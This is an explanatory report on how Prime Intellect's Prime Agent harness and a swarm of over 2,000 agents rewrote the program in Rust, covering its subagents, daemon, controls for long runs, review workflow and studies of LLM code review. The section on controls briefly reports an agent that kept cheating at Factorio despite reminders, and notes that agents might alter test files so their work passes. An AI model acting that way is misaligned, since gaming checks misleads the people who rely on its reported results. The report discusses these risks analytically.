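# How Prime Intellect's AI agents rewrote Prime Agent in Rust

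## The announcement and the background it needs

Prime Agent is an open-source coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write, run and correct software. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company based in San Francisco, launched it in August 2026. On 9 October 2026 the company released a new version with much the same features, completely rewritten from TypeScript into another programming language, Rust. The company says that AI agents wrote nearly all of the new code, and that Prime Agent itself started and directed those agents.

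Kevin Thomas, Sebastian Müller and Seth Karten announced the release on Prime Intellect's blog in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (2026). They report that over two weeks Prime Agent coordinated more than 2,000 agents, which rewrote it "end to end" with as little human intervention as possible. They write that the human work was setting up automatic checks that compared the new program with the old one. After further rounds of measuring and tuning, the new version ran faster and used fewer resources than most competing programs. They say the rewrite also brought Windows support and confines a crash to the session in which it happens.

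### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that continues a given text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. On its own, a model can only return text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step can draw only on the weights and the context, which is the text the model currently has as input.

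An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it acts through software, receives the result and acts again. For example, a user might ask for a repair to a program that crashes on empty files. The model returns a command that runs the program on an empty file. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the command and adds the error message to the model's context. The model then returns an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the tests. The loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The harness also gives the model its tools, memory and working environment. Prime Agent is a harness, as are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though in everyday use "coding agent" means the harness and the model together.

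An agent can start other agents, called subagents, each with its own context and working environment, so a large job doesn't have to fit into one context or proceed one step at a time. Prime Intellect explains in its August launch post, *Prime Agent*, that each subagent is another instance of the same program. A swarm of 2,000 agents is therefore many copies of one harness, each making its own calls to a model.

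The model usually comes from someone else. Terminal Trove's *Prime Agent*, an entry in a directory of command-line software, lists more than 20 providers whose models the harness can call. For the rewrite, the agents mainly called GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. The claim that Prime Agent "rewrote itself" therefore means only that another company's model, running inside the harness, wrote a replacement for the harness. The weights of GLM-5.3 did not change.

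A harness's contribution to what a model can do is hard to measure, and Karten and colleagues report mixed evidence. They report that Prime Agent raised the score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, from 30% to 95.5%. But some of the scores they compare against are official published results rather than runs under matched conditions, and they concede that the comparison does not isolate the harness's effect. On another task, in which agents tried to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model, they found that the choice of harness made little difference to the final records.

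TypeScript is JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, with added labels for the kind of data each part of a program handles. It needs a JavaScript engine to run. Rust is a language whose compiler translates source code into machine code and rejects many kinds of mistake before the program runs. The two languages differ enough that moving a program from one to the other means rewriting it.

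### Prime Intellect and its interest in the result

Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann founded Prime Intellect. *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform* (Rowe, 2024), published in Fortune, described the company as an attempt to combine the industrial power of large private ventures with the public ideals of academic research. The company raised $5.5 million in its first funding round, in April 2024. Axios (2026) reported that it raised $130 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. Radical Ventures led that round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined it.

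Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports total funding of over $150 million, more than 6,000 customers and annualized revenue of over $100 million. Annualized revenue is a recent rate of income scaled up to a year, so the company may not have taken in that much.

The money comes from selling what AI developers need to train and run models. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, the company's home page, offers four main things:

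- training, in which customers adapt an existing model to their own tasks;
- inference, meaning that the company runs a model on its own machines and customers send it requests, in some cases paying per token;
- compute, meaning graphics processors by the hour or in reserved clusters;
- sandboxes, which are isolated temporary computers where an agent can compile and test code without touching anything else.

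Unlike the paid products on that list, the Prime Agent harness is free, but the agents that run in it use tokens, and when they write software they also need somewhere to compile and test it. The rewrite used the company's own services for both. The GLM-5.3 calls went through Prime Inference, and the agents sent their heavy work to more than 10,000 Prime Sandboxes. Thomas and colleagues write that the project stress-tested infrastructure the company has been building for large swarms of agents. Three months earlier, in its funding announcement, Prime Intellect had named agents that work for days and coordinate subagents as one of its main bets.

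The October post is therefore both an engineering report and a demonstration for possible customers. This commercial interest is no reason to think the figures are false, and Prime Intellect is better placed than most to count what its agents used because it has logs from its own inference service and sandboxes. But a company has more reason to publish a successful rewrite than a failed one, so one published success can't be used to estimate a success rate. Prime Intellect also supplied its own tokens and machines, so its costs may differ from what a customer would pay for the same work.

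### From May to October 2026

Prime Agent's code is older than the launch. Terminal Trove dates the first release to 8 May 2026. NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.0.1*, a copy of the notes for that release, describes it as a fork of pi-mono, meaning a copy that a new team develops separately. Pi-mono is the code of pi, an open-source coding agent built by developers outside Prime Intellect, whom the company thanked in the launch post. The program that the agents replaced in the autumn was therefore about five months old as a separate project.

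Prime Intellect launched Prime Agent publicly on 5 August 2026 and promised a full technical report in the launch post. Karten and colleagues supplied it in a paper whose current version dates from 24 August. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it if they keep the copyright notice. The version in early August was 0.3.2. By early September, the list of releases in NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.3.2* had reached 0.9.1. All these versions came before the Rust release.

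The dates of the rewrite are less exact. The October post includes an animation of the recorded agent sessions, and its clock stops at 15:59 on 1 October, eight days before the release. If the two weeks that Thomas and colleagues mention ended there, the agents began in the middle of September. Thomas and colleagues say that people at the company found most of the remaining bugs and differences by using the new version, and that this guided further work on missing features and reliability. They do not date that work, but some of it may well have happened in those eight days. Somebody also had to design the checks before the agents could rely on them. "Two weeks" therefore probably refers to the agents' main effort, and the time from the decision to the finished product was probably longer.

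The Rust version came out on 9 October. It added beta support for Windows and installation through Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs. The August version installed on Linux or macOS, as Open Source For You reported at the time.

### What the usage totals count

Thomas and colleagues open their post by reporting more than 300,000 downloads and more than 8 trillion tokens processed since the August launch, neither of which measures the number of users.

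Downloads exceed users when people install a program more than once. Prime Agent went through many versions in its first weeks, and if every update counts as a download, a user who kept updating was counted several times. Automated systems that install the program on each new machine add more downloads. The total also includes people who tried the program once and stopped using it.

The token total, which is in the trillions, is a poor measure of how much new text or code the models produced, because agents process the same text over and over. At each turn, the harness normally sends the model the whole context again, plus the latest result. If each turn of a 50-turn session adds 2,000 tokens, the finished context is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million. Providers commonly store the repeated part and charge less for it, but it may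 still count as processed. Thomas and colleagues do not divide the total into input, repeated input and output.

The two totals give an average of about 27 million tokens per download, or about ten sessions of the size just described. Usage was probably very uneven. The rewrite alone used more than 200 billion tokens, about 7,500 times the average. If the company included the rewrite in its token total, it accounts for about 2.5% of that total. Prime Intellect also ran other large experiments with Prime Agent over the summer. The share from outside customers is unknown.

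It is also unclear how Prime Intellect could know the total. Users can connect Prime Agent to other providers with their own access keys, and those requests need not pass through Prime Intellect's servers. The first release removed the signals that pi had sent to its developers at each installation and update. Unless later versions report usage in some other way, the 8 trillion figure is either an estimate or a count of the traffic the company can see. If it is a count, the true total would be higher.

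### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about the rewrite comes from the October post. Little independent reporting on it had appeared by early December 2026. Axios covered the funding round, and Open Source For You covered the August launch, mostly by repeating the company's benchmark scores.

Because the code is public, anyone can install the old and new versions on one machine and compare their startup time and memory use, or read the Rust source and judge its quality. The repository's history can also show when code was added and under whose account. The code is much weaker evidence about the process, since the finished version doesn't show how many agents worked on it, how many attempts they threw away, or how often a person corrected them. The company's word is the main evidence on those points.

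The technical paper by Karten and colleagues is the fullest description of how Prime Agent works, but it covers only the TypeScript version, not the rewrite. All eleven authors, including the three who wrote the October post, list Prime Intellect as an affiliation. The paper still includes results unfavourable to the product, such as the training task on which the harness made little difference.

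There is also reason to treat the company's first figures as provisional. In its launch post, the company compared Prime Agent with Codex on OOLONG, a test of how well a system gathers information scattered across a long text, using the same OpenAI model in both harnesses. Prime Agent scored 0.940 and Codex 0.500. In the 24 August version of the paper, Prime Agent's score is unchanged but Codex's is 0.900, which cuts the lead from 0.44 to 0.04. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these scores, so even the smaller lead may be noise.

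## How Prime Agent runs models, subagents and sessions

The rewrite relied on features that Prime Agent already had in August, when it was still written in TypeScript. Prime Agent could start subagents from code, keep them running in the background and pass messages between them. Much of this design follows from an early choice to give the model a Python session instead of separate tools.

### A Python session as the only tool

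Coding agents commonly give the model a fixed list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for searching folders. The model names a tool and fills in the details. Pi, the program Prime Agent descends from, worked this way. According to the release notes copied by NewReleases, the first release of Prime Agent removed pi's tools for reading, writing, listing and searching files and made IPython the default instead.

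IPython is an interactive version of Python. The model writes code, a separate process called the kernel runs it, and the harness returns the printed output. The kernel keeps running between turns, so a variable set in one turn is still there in the next. In the launch post, Karten and colleagues describe the kernel as the model's only tool. The model opens files with ordinary Python commands, uses other tools through modules that the kernel loads at the start, and starts subagents with a function named `rlm`.

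Suppose an agent has to find out why a test run failed from a log of 50,000 lines. It can load the log into a variable, select the lines that contain "error" and print the first ten. Only those ten lines enter the context. Two turns later, it can query the same variable again. A conventional search tool could also find the ten lines, but Python lets the agent filter the log, count the errors by type and compare them with yesterday's log in one step, without reading the intermediate results.

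The same freedom makes mistakes more dangerous. E2B, which provides sandboxes with Prime Agent already installed, warns that the program has no approval prompts and runs the model's code with the user's own permissions. A faulty command can therefore delete any folder that the user could delete. E2B says Prime Agent's developers recommend running it inside a sandbox for this reason. Approval prompts would hardly have worked for the rewrite, because hundreds of agents were running code at once.

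### How one agent starts another

A parent agent that wants to hand out two jobs could run this code in its Python session:

```python
from pathlib import Path

parser = await rlm(
    "Port the settings parser to Rust and test it. Message me the outcome.",
    name="settings-parser",
)
menus = await rlm(
    "List every menu command in the old program. Message me the list.",
    name="menu-commands",
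)

# Both subagents are at work; the parent carries on.
remaining = list(Path("src").rglob("*.ts"))
print(len(remaining))
```

The first call goes through these steps:

1. The parent calls `rlm` with a task in plain English and a name for the subagent.
2. The harness creates and schedules a new session and at once returns a handle, a small object that identifies the subagent. In Python, `await` pauses the code until a function has finished, but `rlm` finishes as soon as the harness has accepted the task.
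3. The subagent starts with its own context, kernel and history. It has some information about the workspace, but the parent has to put anything else it needs into the task or into a file.
4. The parent goes on to its next line of code, which here starts a second subagent.
5. When the parser is ready, the subagent calls `agent_message.send(...)` with the parent as the receiver, and the harness delivers the text to the parent as a message.
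6. The parent can reply with a correction or a further question. The subagent still has its variables and history, so it can continue from where it stopped.

If `rlm` waited for the answer, twenty 15-minute tasks started one after another would take five hours. Starting them together would take about 15 minutes if the machine and the model provider can handle the load. A program could also wait for the whole batch, but then one three-hour task would delay the other nineteen results. With messages, the parent can process each result when it arrives.

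Long waits can also exceed time limits. Prime Intellect's *Recursive Language Models* (January 2026), a post on an earlier system, describes experiments in which the model called other models from inside a Python command. Each command had a limit of 120 seconds, which restricted the use of such calls, according to the post. Porting a component of a large program takes far longer than that.

An agent uses no tokens between turns. Within weeks of the launch, the developers changed the standing instructions so that an agent waiting for an answer should end its turn instead of sleeping or repeatedly checking, as NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.7.4* records.

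The drawback is that the parent gets an answer only if the subagent sends one, so both tasks in the example end with a request for a message. If a subagent stops without reporting, the parent has to notice, which it can do using a read-only function that shows the status and latest messages of related sessions.

### Recursive Language Models

The name `rlm` stands for Recursive Language Model. Alex Zhang, who later co-wrote the Prime Agent paper, introduced the idea in a blog post in October 2025, and Zhang, Kraska and Khattab developed it in full in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). They start from the problem that a model's context has a maximum length and that the quality of its answers falls well before the context is full. The common remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. This works when the early details no longer matter but fails when an answer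 depends on nearly every line.

Zhang and colleagues keep the whole prompt outside the model's context by storing it as a variable in a Python session. The model at first sees only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the variable or cuts it into pieces. The code can call a model on each piece and store the answers in new variables. The system shortens whatever the code prints so that the model can't print the entire text. In Prime Intellect's January version, the default limit was 8,192 characters per turn.

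Because the calls come from code, a three-line loop can start a thousand of them. In many earlier systems the model had to write out every call, so its output length limited the number of subagents. If a context holds *K* tokens and each turn adds *c*, the model at the top has at most *K*/*c* turns. GPT-5, the main model in the experiments, had a context of 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens a turn it would have 136 turns. Each turn can start any number of calls, so the system as a whole can read far more than 272,000 tokens.

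Zhang and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of keeping text outside the context and calling further models. On a test that requires comparing almost all pairs of entries in a list of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the Python session but no further calls, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. Both helped on this test, although it has only 20 questions.

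On questions about large collections of source code, which are closer to the rewrite, the second part added little. GPT-5 scored 24.0 alone, 58.0 with the Python session, 62.0 with one level of calls and 58.0 with three. OpenCode, a conventional coding agent, reached 64.0 when the researchers put the source code in a file instead of the prompt. With a second model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls lowered the score from 66.0 to 56.0. For understanding code, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the text outside the context. But these tests measure only the quality of answers, and in a large rewrite subagents also need to save time.

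Models don't automatically use such a system well. In Prime Intellect's January experiments with GPT-5-mini, the recursive setup lowered scores on mathematics problems. It also lowered scores on web research, unless the prompt explained how to split up a question. The company attributed the lower scores to a lack of training and expected training to fix the problem. In August it still had no model trained for Prime Agent, and Karten and colleagues write that models struggle to decide how to use subagents and what information to keep.

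A call in Prime Agent creates a lasting session that can run for hours and that the parent can contact again. In the original design by Zhang and colleagues, a call returns an answer, which the code stores in a variable.

### Four levels of state

Karten and colleagues sort everything an agent can draw on into four levels, by analogy with a computer's fast and slow memory.

| Level | What it holds | How it changes |
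|---|---|---|
| L0 | the model's weights | further training |
| L1 | the active context | new text and compaction |
| L2 | Python variables and subagent sessions | the agent creates, summarizes or deletes them |
| L3 | histories, files, stored notes and skills on disk | the harness adds events, and the agent edits its notes |

A variable in L2 affects the model only after code prints some of it into the context. Likewise, an old message on disk has no effect until the agent looks it up or the harness inserts it.

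Compaction replaces the old conversation in the context with a summary, but the original events stay on disk, where the agent can search them with Python. Compaction therefore loses less information than in a system that keeps only the summary. An agent that has worked for six hours can recover the exact text of an error from the first hour, provided it realizes that the summary left something out.

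Variables are less likely to persist than the history on disk, although the launch post says the agent keeps access to information stored in them during very long sessions. The harness regularly saves a copy of the kernel's contents, called a snapshot, and large variables slowed later turns. According to NewReleases, version 0.7.4 fixed this by leaving large variables out of the snapshots and deleting them when the context is compacted. An agent that will need a large dataset later should therefore write it to a file.

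### The daemon and its messages

Prime Agent uses a daemon, a background program, to manage all sessions on a machine. The daemon keeps running when the user closes the window in which a session started, so the agent doesn't stop. Users can connect to any session, read its history, type an instruction and disconnect without interrupting the work. Subagents appear in the same interface, so a user can open a subagent three levels down and correct it directly.

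In the August version, the daemon ran each root session and all its subagents in one worker process. If the worker crashed, other root sessions could continue, and the daemon rebuilt the lost tree of agents from disk. But the crash still interrupted every agent in that tree, and one tree can contain hundreds. The Rust version runs each session in its own worker.

The harness appends each message, model change and compaction summary to a history file as a new line and never alters earlier lines. To return to an earlier point and try something else, it moves a marker to that line and continues from there, leaving the abandoned attempt in the file. After a crash, the daemon reads the history and the latest snapshot and resumes the session under the same identity. Some things can't be saved in a snapshot, such as an open network connection or a running compiler, so the agent or harness has to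 restart them.

A session is running during a turn, idle between turns, and inactive once the daemon has unloaded it from memory. The daemon can unload a subagent after 30 minutes without activity, and reloads it from disk when an agent or a person addresses it. This lets a parent keep hundreds of finished subagents available for later questions without holding them all in memory.

Messages also pass through the daemon, which queues them until the receiver is active. An agent can message only its parent, children and siblings, a rule meant to keep unrelated sessions from disturbing each other. The daemon identifies these relatives from a permanent record of which agent started which. NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.7.3* describes the version that introduced this record. Earlier versions worked out the relationships from the session files.

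The shape of the tree determines how much the rule restricts messaging. If one parent has 2,000 children, they are all siblings, and about two million pairs of them can exchange messages. If the same 2,000 agents work in 20 groups of 100, each group under its own coordinator, only about 100,000 pairs can. Agents in different groups must communicate through their coordinators, and each relayed message takes up space in the coordinators' contexts.

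The rewrite's recorded session trees extend three levels below the parent. Prime Agent allowed fewer by default in late summer, when the developers raised the limit from one level to two, as NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.8.1* shows. Thomas and colleagues count 16,758 messages between 2,209 agents, or about 7.6 per agent. With so few messages, the agents probably shared most of their results through the code itself.

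The August paper contains no run with so many agents working at once. In its most detailed example, an agent played the factory-building game Factorio for seven days and started 633 subagents in 149 waves. At most seven worked at the same time, and none started subagents of its own.

### Controls for long runs

An agent normally stops and waits for the user when it considers its answer complete. In a run that lasts for days, it might wait all night. Prime Agent has three ways to keep a session going.

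A goal is an objective that the harness repeats to the agent every turn until the agent calls `goal.complete()`. The user can attach a token budget to it. A heartbeat is a message that the harness inserts at set times, such as every half hour, to make the agent check on its subagents. Autonomous mode starts another turn whenever the agent stops and can require a test to pass before the session ends.

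For that test, the user names a command, such as the one that runs a project's automatic checks. If the command fails, the harness returns part of its output to the agent, which tries again. The harness doesn't repeat a failed test if no file has changed since the last attempt. The user can also limit turns, tokens and elapsed time, and the session stops when it reaches a limit, even if the test has never passed. Whoever supervises the run must therefore check whether a stopped session succeeded or reached a limit.

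These controls are not equally reliable. With a goal, the agent decides whether it has finished, so an overconfident agent can stop too early. A test doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, but it catches only the faults it covers, and an agent with access to the test files might change them. A heartbeat is text that the model may ignore. In another Factorio run, the agent kept cheating despite regular reminders not to.

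The controls also had bugs during the summer. According to NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.3.0*, old heartbeats had reopened sessions that users had archived or deleted. Version 0.7.4 fixed an error that could leave a goal stalled after an automatic compaction. Long runs were especially exposed to it because they fill their contexts repeatedly.

The harness adds up the tokens used by the root agent and all its descendants, so an agent can't make a job appear to use fewer tokens by delegating it. Prime Intellect presumably calculated its total of 228.7 billion tokens for the rewrite this way.

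### What a Python process per agent costs

Each subagent needs a Python process in addition to the harness. Starting the process takes processor time, mostly to load Python and its modules, and the process occupies memory for as long as the subagent stays loaded. If each process used 100 megabytes, for example, 100 of them would use about 10 gigabytes before any agent had loaded data.

Before the public launch, the developers found that when an agent started many subagents together, all their kernels started at once and left the machine with too little capacity for anything else, according to NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.2.4*. Version 0.2.4 limited simultaneous kernel starts to twice the number of processor cores, with a maximum of 16. On Linux, it also began creating new kernels by copying a single process that had already loaded the modules. These copies start faster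 and share memory with the original until one of them changes it.

For the rewrite, Thomas and colleagues used two eight-core machines, each running more than 100 subagents and their kernels at a time, or over twelve Python processes per core. This was probably feasible because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which ran elsewhere on Prime Intellect's inference service. Compiling Rust, however, keeps a processor busy throughout. A few dozen agents compiling at once would have overloaded either machine, so the agents sent this work to the sandboxes.

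The 30-minute rule adds to memory use when tasks are short. If a parent starts ten subagents a minute and each works for ten minutes, about 100 are working at any time. Each then stays loaded for another half hour, so the machine holds about 400 kernels, three quarters of them idle. A parent can avoid this by deleting subagents it no longer needs, but it can't ask them anything afterwards.

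## How the rewrite was divided among more than 2,000 agents

One root agent assigned the work for the whole rewrite. Thomas and colleagues report that it wrote no product code so that it could watch every task, merge finished work, and discuss priorities and decisions with people at the company. An agent that only coordinates also has more room in its context for the state of the project.

In August, Karten and colleagues had described Prime Agent as a harness that leaves strategy to the model. For the rewrite, Prime Intellect set more of the strategy itself. Every task went through the same four stages, and the structure of the old program determined which tasks came first.

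### Ordering the tasks

A topological order puts each task after everything it depends on. For example, code that reopens a saved session depends on code that reads the session's history file. Subagents sorted these dependencies, and the root agent divided the work according to that order.

The dependencies also limit how much time extra agents can save. In this invented example, the numbers are hours of work, and each task needs the tasks to its left:

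```text
shared types (2) ─┬─ history reader (4) ──┬─ session resume (5) ─┬─ session list (3)
                  ├─ daemon messages (5) ─┘                      │
                  ├─ terminal drawing (6) ───────────────────────┘
                  └─ model client (3)
```

One agent needs 28 hours for all seven tasks. The longest chain leads from the shared types through the daemon messages and session resume to the session list, and takes 2 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 15 hours. Two agents can finish everything in 15 hours if one works through the chain while the other writes the history reader, the terminal drawing and the model client. Adding more agents, even 2,000, would save no more time. In general, if the tasks contain *W* hours of work and the longest chain takes *L* hours, *N* agents need at least *W*/*N* or *L* hours, whichever is longer.

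The project can finish sooner only if its longest chain gets shorter. If two agents can each write half of the daemon messages, that chain shrinks to 12.5 hours, but the project still takes 14 because the chain through the history reader is now the longest. With a third agent available, three hours of repairs to the model client don't delay the project, while three hours of repairs to the daemon messages do.

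A rewrite is better suited to many agents than a new program is, because the old code already shows what each part has to do. Agents can start planning many features at once, and an implementer can write code that calls an unfinished component if it knows how that component should behave. That code and the component can't be tested together until both exist.

### Four agents for each task

Thomas and colleagues organized each task as a finite state machine, a process with fixed stages and fixed rules for moving between them. A planner specifies the feature, an implementer writes it, a reviewer looks for faults in the code, and a verifier compiles it and runs the checks. If the feature fails review or verification, it goes back to the implementer with the findings. Once it passes both, it becomes part of the program. An implementer therefore can't declare its own work finished, whereas an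 agent with an ordinary goal can.

Resuming a saved session shows how this works. The stages and rules below are those of the rewrite, but the details are only an illustration:

1. The planner reads the TypeScript code and writes a specification. The program must read the history file, find the marker that shows where the conversation continues, reload the Python variables from the snapshot and display the conversation. The planner adds a parity check, in which both versions open the same saved session and must produce the same result.
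2. The implementer writes the Rust code in its own working folder and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main code.
3. The reviewer, a different model with its own context, looks for reasons to reject the pull request. It finds that the program crashes if the last line of the history file is incomplete, which can happen when a computer loses power while writing. The feature goes back to the implementer.
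4. The implementer fixes the crash, and the reviewer finds nothing more. The verifier compiles the code in a fresh sandbox and runs the parity check. The Rust version displays messages from an abandoned attempt that the TypeScript version leaves out, so the feature goes back again.
5. The third version passes both the review and the verification. The root agent merges it, and work that depends on session resume can proceed.

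The planner has the most influence over the result because it writes both the specification and the check. Having the planner write the check stops the implementer from choosing an easy test for its own code. But if the planner overlooks the abandoned attempt, the implementer may never handle it and the verifier may never test it, so only the reviewer would have a chance to notice the omission.

Prime Intellect plans to build the pattern into Prime Agent, so that users can define a workflow like this once and reuse it.

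### Separate working copies

Each implementer wrote its code in its own worktree in Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code. A worktree is a separate folder with its own copy of the files and its own line of changes, connected to the same project history.

In separate worktrees, each agent sees only its own unfinished changes. If a hundred agents edited one folder instead, they would constantly break each other's work. For example, while one agent was halfway through changing a shared data type, the code wouldn't compile, and another agent testing the settings parser would get errors unrelated to settings.

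The conflicts then appear when the changes are merged. Git can usually combine changes to different parts of a file, but when two agents have changed the same lines, someone has to decide between them. Changes that work separately but fail together are harder to notice. Suppose one agent changes a time limit from seconds to milliseconds and updates every place that uses it, while another adds new code that still expects seconds. Git reports no conflict, and the Rust compiler accepts the result if both values are plain numbers. Only a test of the merged program would reveal the fault. The topological order reduces this risk for tasks that depend on each other, because the later one can start from merged code. It helps less with tasks that run at the same time.

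### GLM-5.3 and the mistakes it misses

Most of the agents ran on GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2 further without changing its architecture. It has 753 billion weights but uses 40 billion for any one token, and it accepts up to 1 million tokens of context. On an index of nine tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, it scored 60, level with Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, and three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each index task cost $0.68 with GLM-5.3 and $2.34 with Opus 5. For a swarm that runs for two weeks, the lower price probably matters more than the three points.

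GLM-5.3 writes good code when it starts from good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 and nine other models on chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded the code after each request, but the agent never saw the results.

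GLM-5.3 completed 93.4% of requests when it started from the original developers' code, and 92.8% when it started from its own code after tests had confirmed it. But at the end of a full chain, the code passed all the hidden tests in 51.2% of attempts. Undetected mistakes explain much of the gap. When no earlier request was still failing, GLM-5.3 succeeded on the next one 93.2% of the time. That rate fell to 86.6% with one earlier request still failing, and to 82.9% with three or more. Part of the drop occurs because hard requests tend to come together, but Cuadron and Gupta found that the same requests failed less often when agents started from the developers' code.

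In a topological order, nearly every task builds on earlier ones. A missed mistake in the shared types could affect hundreds of later tasks, which is a good reason to check each feature before merging it.

Their experiment also supports sending the findings back to the implementer. Without feedback, GLM-5.3 repaired 15.7% of newly failing tests during the next request, compared with 49.2% after one message that verification had failed. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of being told only that the work was wrong. Many of the projects were small, and all were in Python, so the percentages may not apply to a large Rust program.

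### Whether models judge their own code too kindly

Thomas and colleagues used separate agents to write and review code because, they say, an agent is biased when it evaluates its own code. The reviewer was a different model from the implementer and had a fresh context. Recent studies give some support to each choice, though less than one might expect.

Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output self-preference. For code, tests give an independent standard, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses them to define a bias coefficient, which compares a judge's verdicts on one author's programs with the test results. If the judge accepts more programs than pass their tests, the coefficient is positive and the judge is too lenient. The coefficient can be zero even when every verdict is wrong, for example when five of ten programs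 are correct and the judge accepts only the other five.

Without such a standard, researchers can easily mistake quality for bias. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may do so because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for confusing the two.

The bias also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that earlier research found it most clearly when models rated free-form text. The paper's own experiment tested whether four models were less willing to accept a correct change to a draft if they had written the draft themselves. A program could verify that the change was correct, and the bias was weak or absent. The experiment covered instruction following, not programming, but it suggests that self-preference matters less when a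 test can check the answer.

A model that misunderstood the specification while writing may misunderstand it in the same way while reviewing, especially if its earlier reasoning is still in the context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context helps by planting 150 errors across 30 samples of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. It scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors they find with the share of their reports that are correct. A perfect reviewer gets 100%. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference from the fresh session could easily be chance, so the advantage of a fresh context is uncertain. All of these reviewers performed poorly.

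Whether it helps to have a different model review the code depends on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program. The table shows how many of these programs passed hidden tests.

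| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, so self-review can help. Claude improved them more when it reviewed them, fixing 26 and breaking 5. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a stronger one. It also used short, self-contained problems, which are much easier to review than a change to a large program.

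A poor reviewer does less damage in Prime Intellect's workflow because it sends findings to the implementer instead of replacing the code. The verifier also runs the checks before the change is merged, so a wrong finding mostly wastes time.

Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models judge 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them. Half of the programs were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same model. The judges were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models, including GLM-5.3, were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

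A strict reviewer is probably better for this workflow, because a lenient one that accepts nearly everything leaves the verifier to catch almost all the faults. If a strict reviewer rejects half of all correct changes, a correct change needs two reviews on average, assuming each attempt is independent. The extra round is fairly safe. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct work by two OpenAI models, about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working.

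A second model also isn't an independent check, because models tend to notice the same bugs. *PROBE* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same code and compared its findings with those of other models. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed. A second model may therefore find few of the bugs that the first one misses.

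Reviewers do better when they can list suspected faults instead of giving one verdict. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the five most important findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of known bugs in a set of pull requests. The same setup did up to 25.5% worse on a company's internal code, where finding a bug more often required specialist knowledge or running the program. Prime Intellect's reviewer had to look for reasons to reject a change, so it was closer to this setup than to a simple vote. But it is hard to tell from the share of known bugs covered how many of the other findings were false alarms.

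The post does not name the reviewing model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was stronger or stricter than GLM-5.3. The post reports over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3 and a total of 228.7 billion, so up to 28.7 billion may have come from other models, although "over 200 billion" may be a round number.

### What the number 2,209 counts

Thomas and colleagues publish separate totals for writing the new version and for making it faster. The last column shows averages calculated from their figures.

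| Part of the work | Agents | Tokens | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation, with planning and feedback | 1,981 | 192.99 billion | 97 million |
| Performance work | 228 | 35.70 billion | 157 million |
| Total | 2,209 | 228.70 billion | 104 million |

Agents working on performance each used about 60% more tokens than agents working on the implementation. They may have gone through more rounds of changing the code and measuring the result, or they may have had longer contexts.

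Most of the average 104 million tokens must be repeated context. If a session adds 2,000 tokens per turn and never compacts its context, it reaches 104 million after about 320 turns, when its context is about 640,000 tokens long. If compaction keeps the context at an average of 100,000 tokens, the session reaches the same total after about 1,000 turns. Either way, the typical agent worked for at least several hours, unless a few very large sessions raised the average.

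The run used 2,209 agents in total over two weeks. The two machines could each run over 100 subagents at a time, for a combined capacity of somewhat more than 200, about a tenth of the total. As agents finished their work and stopped, new ones replaced them.

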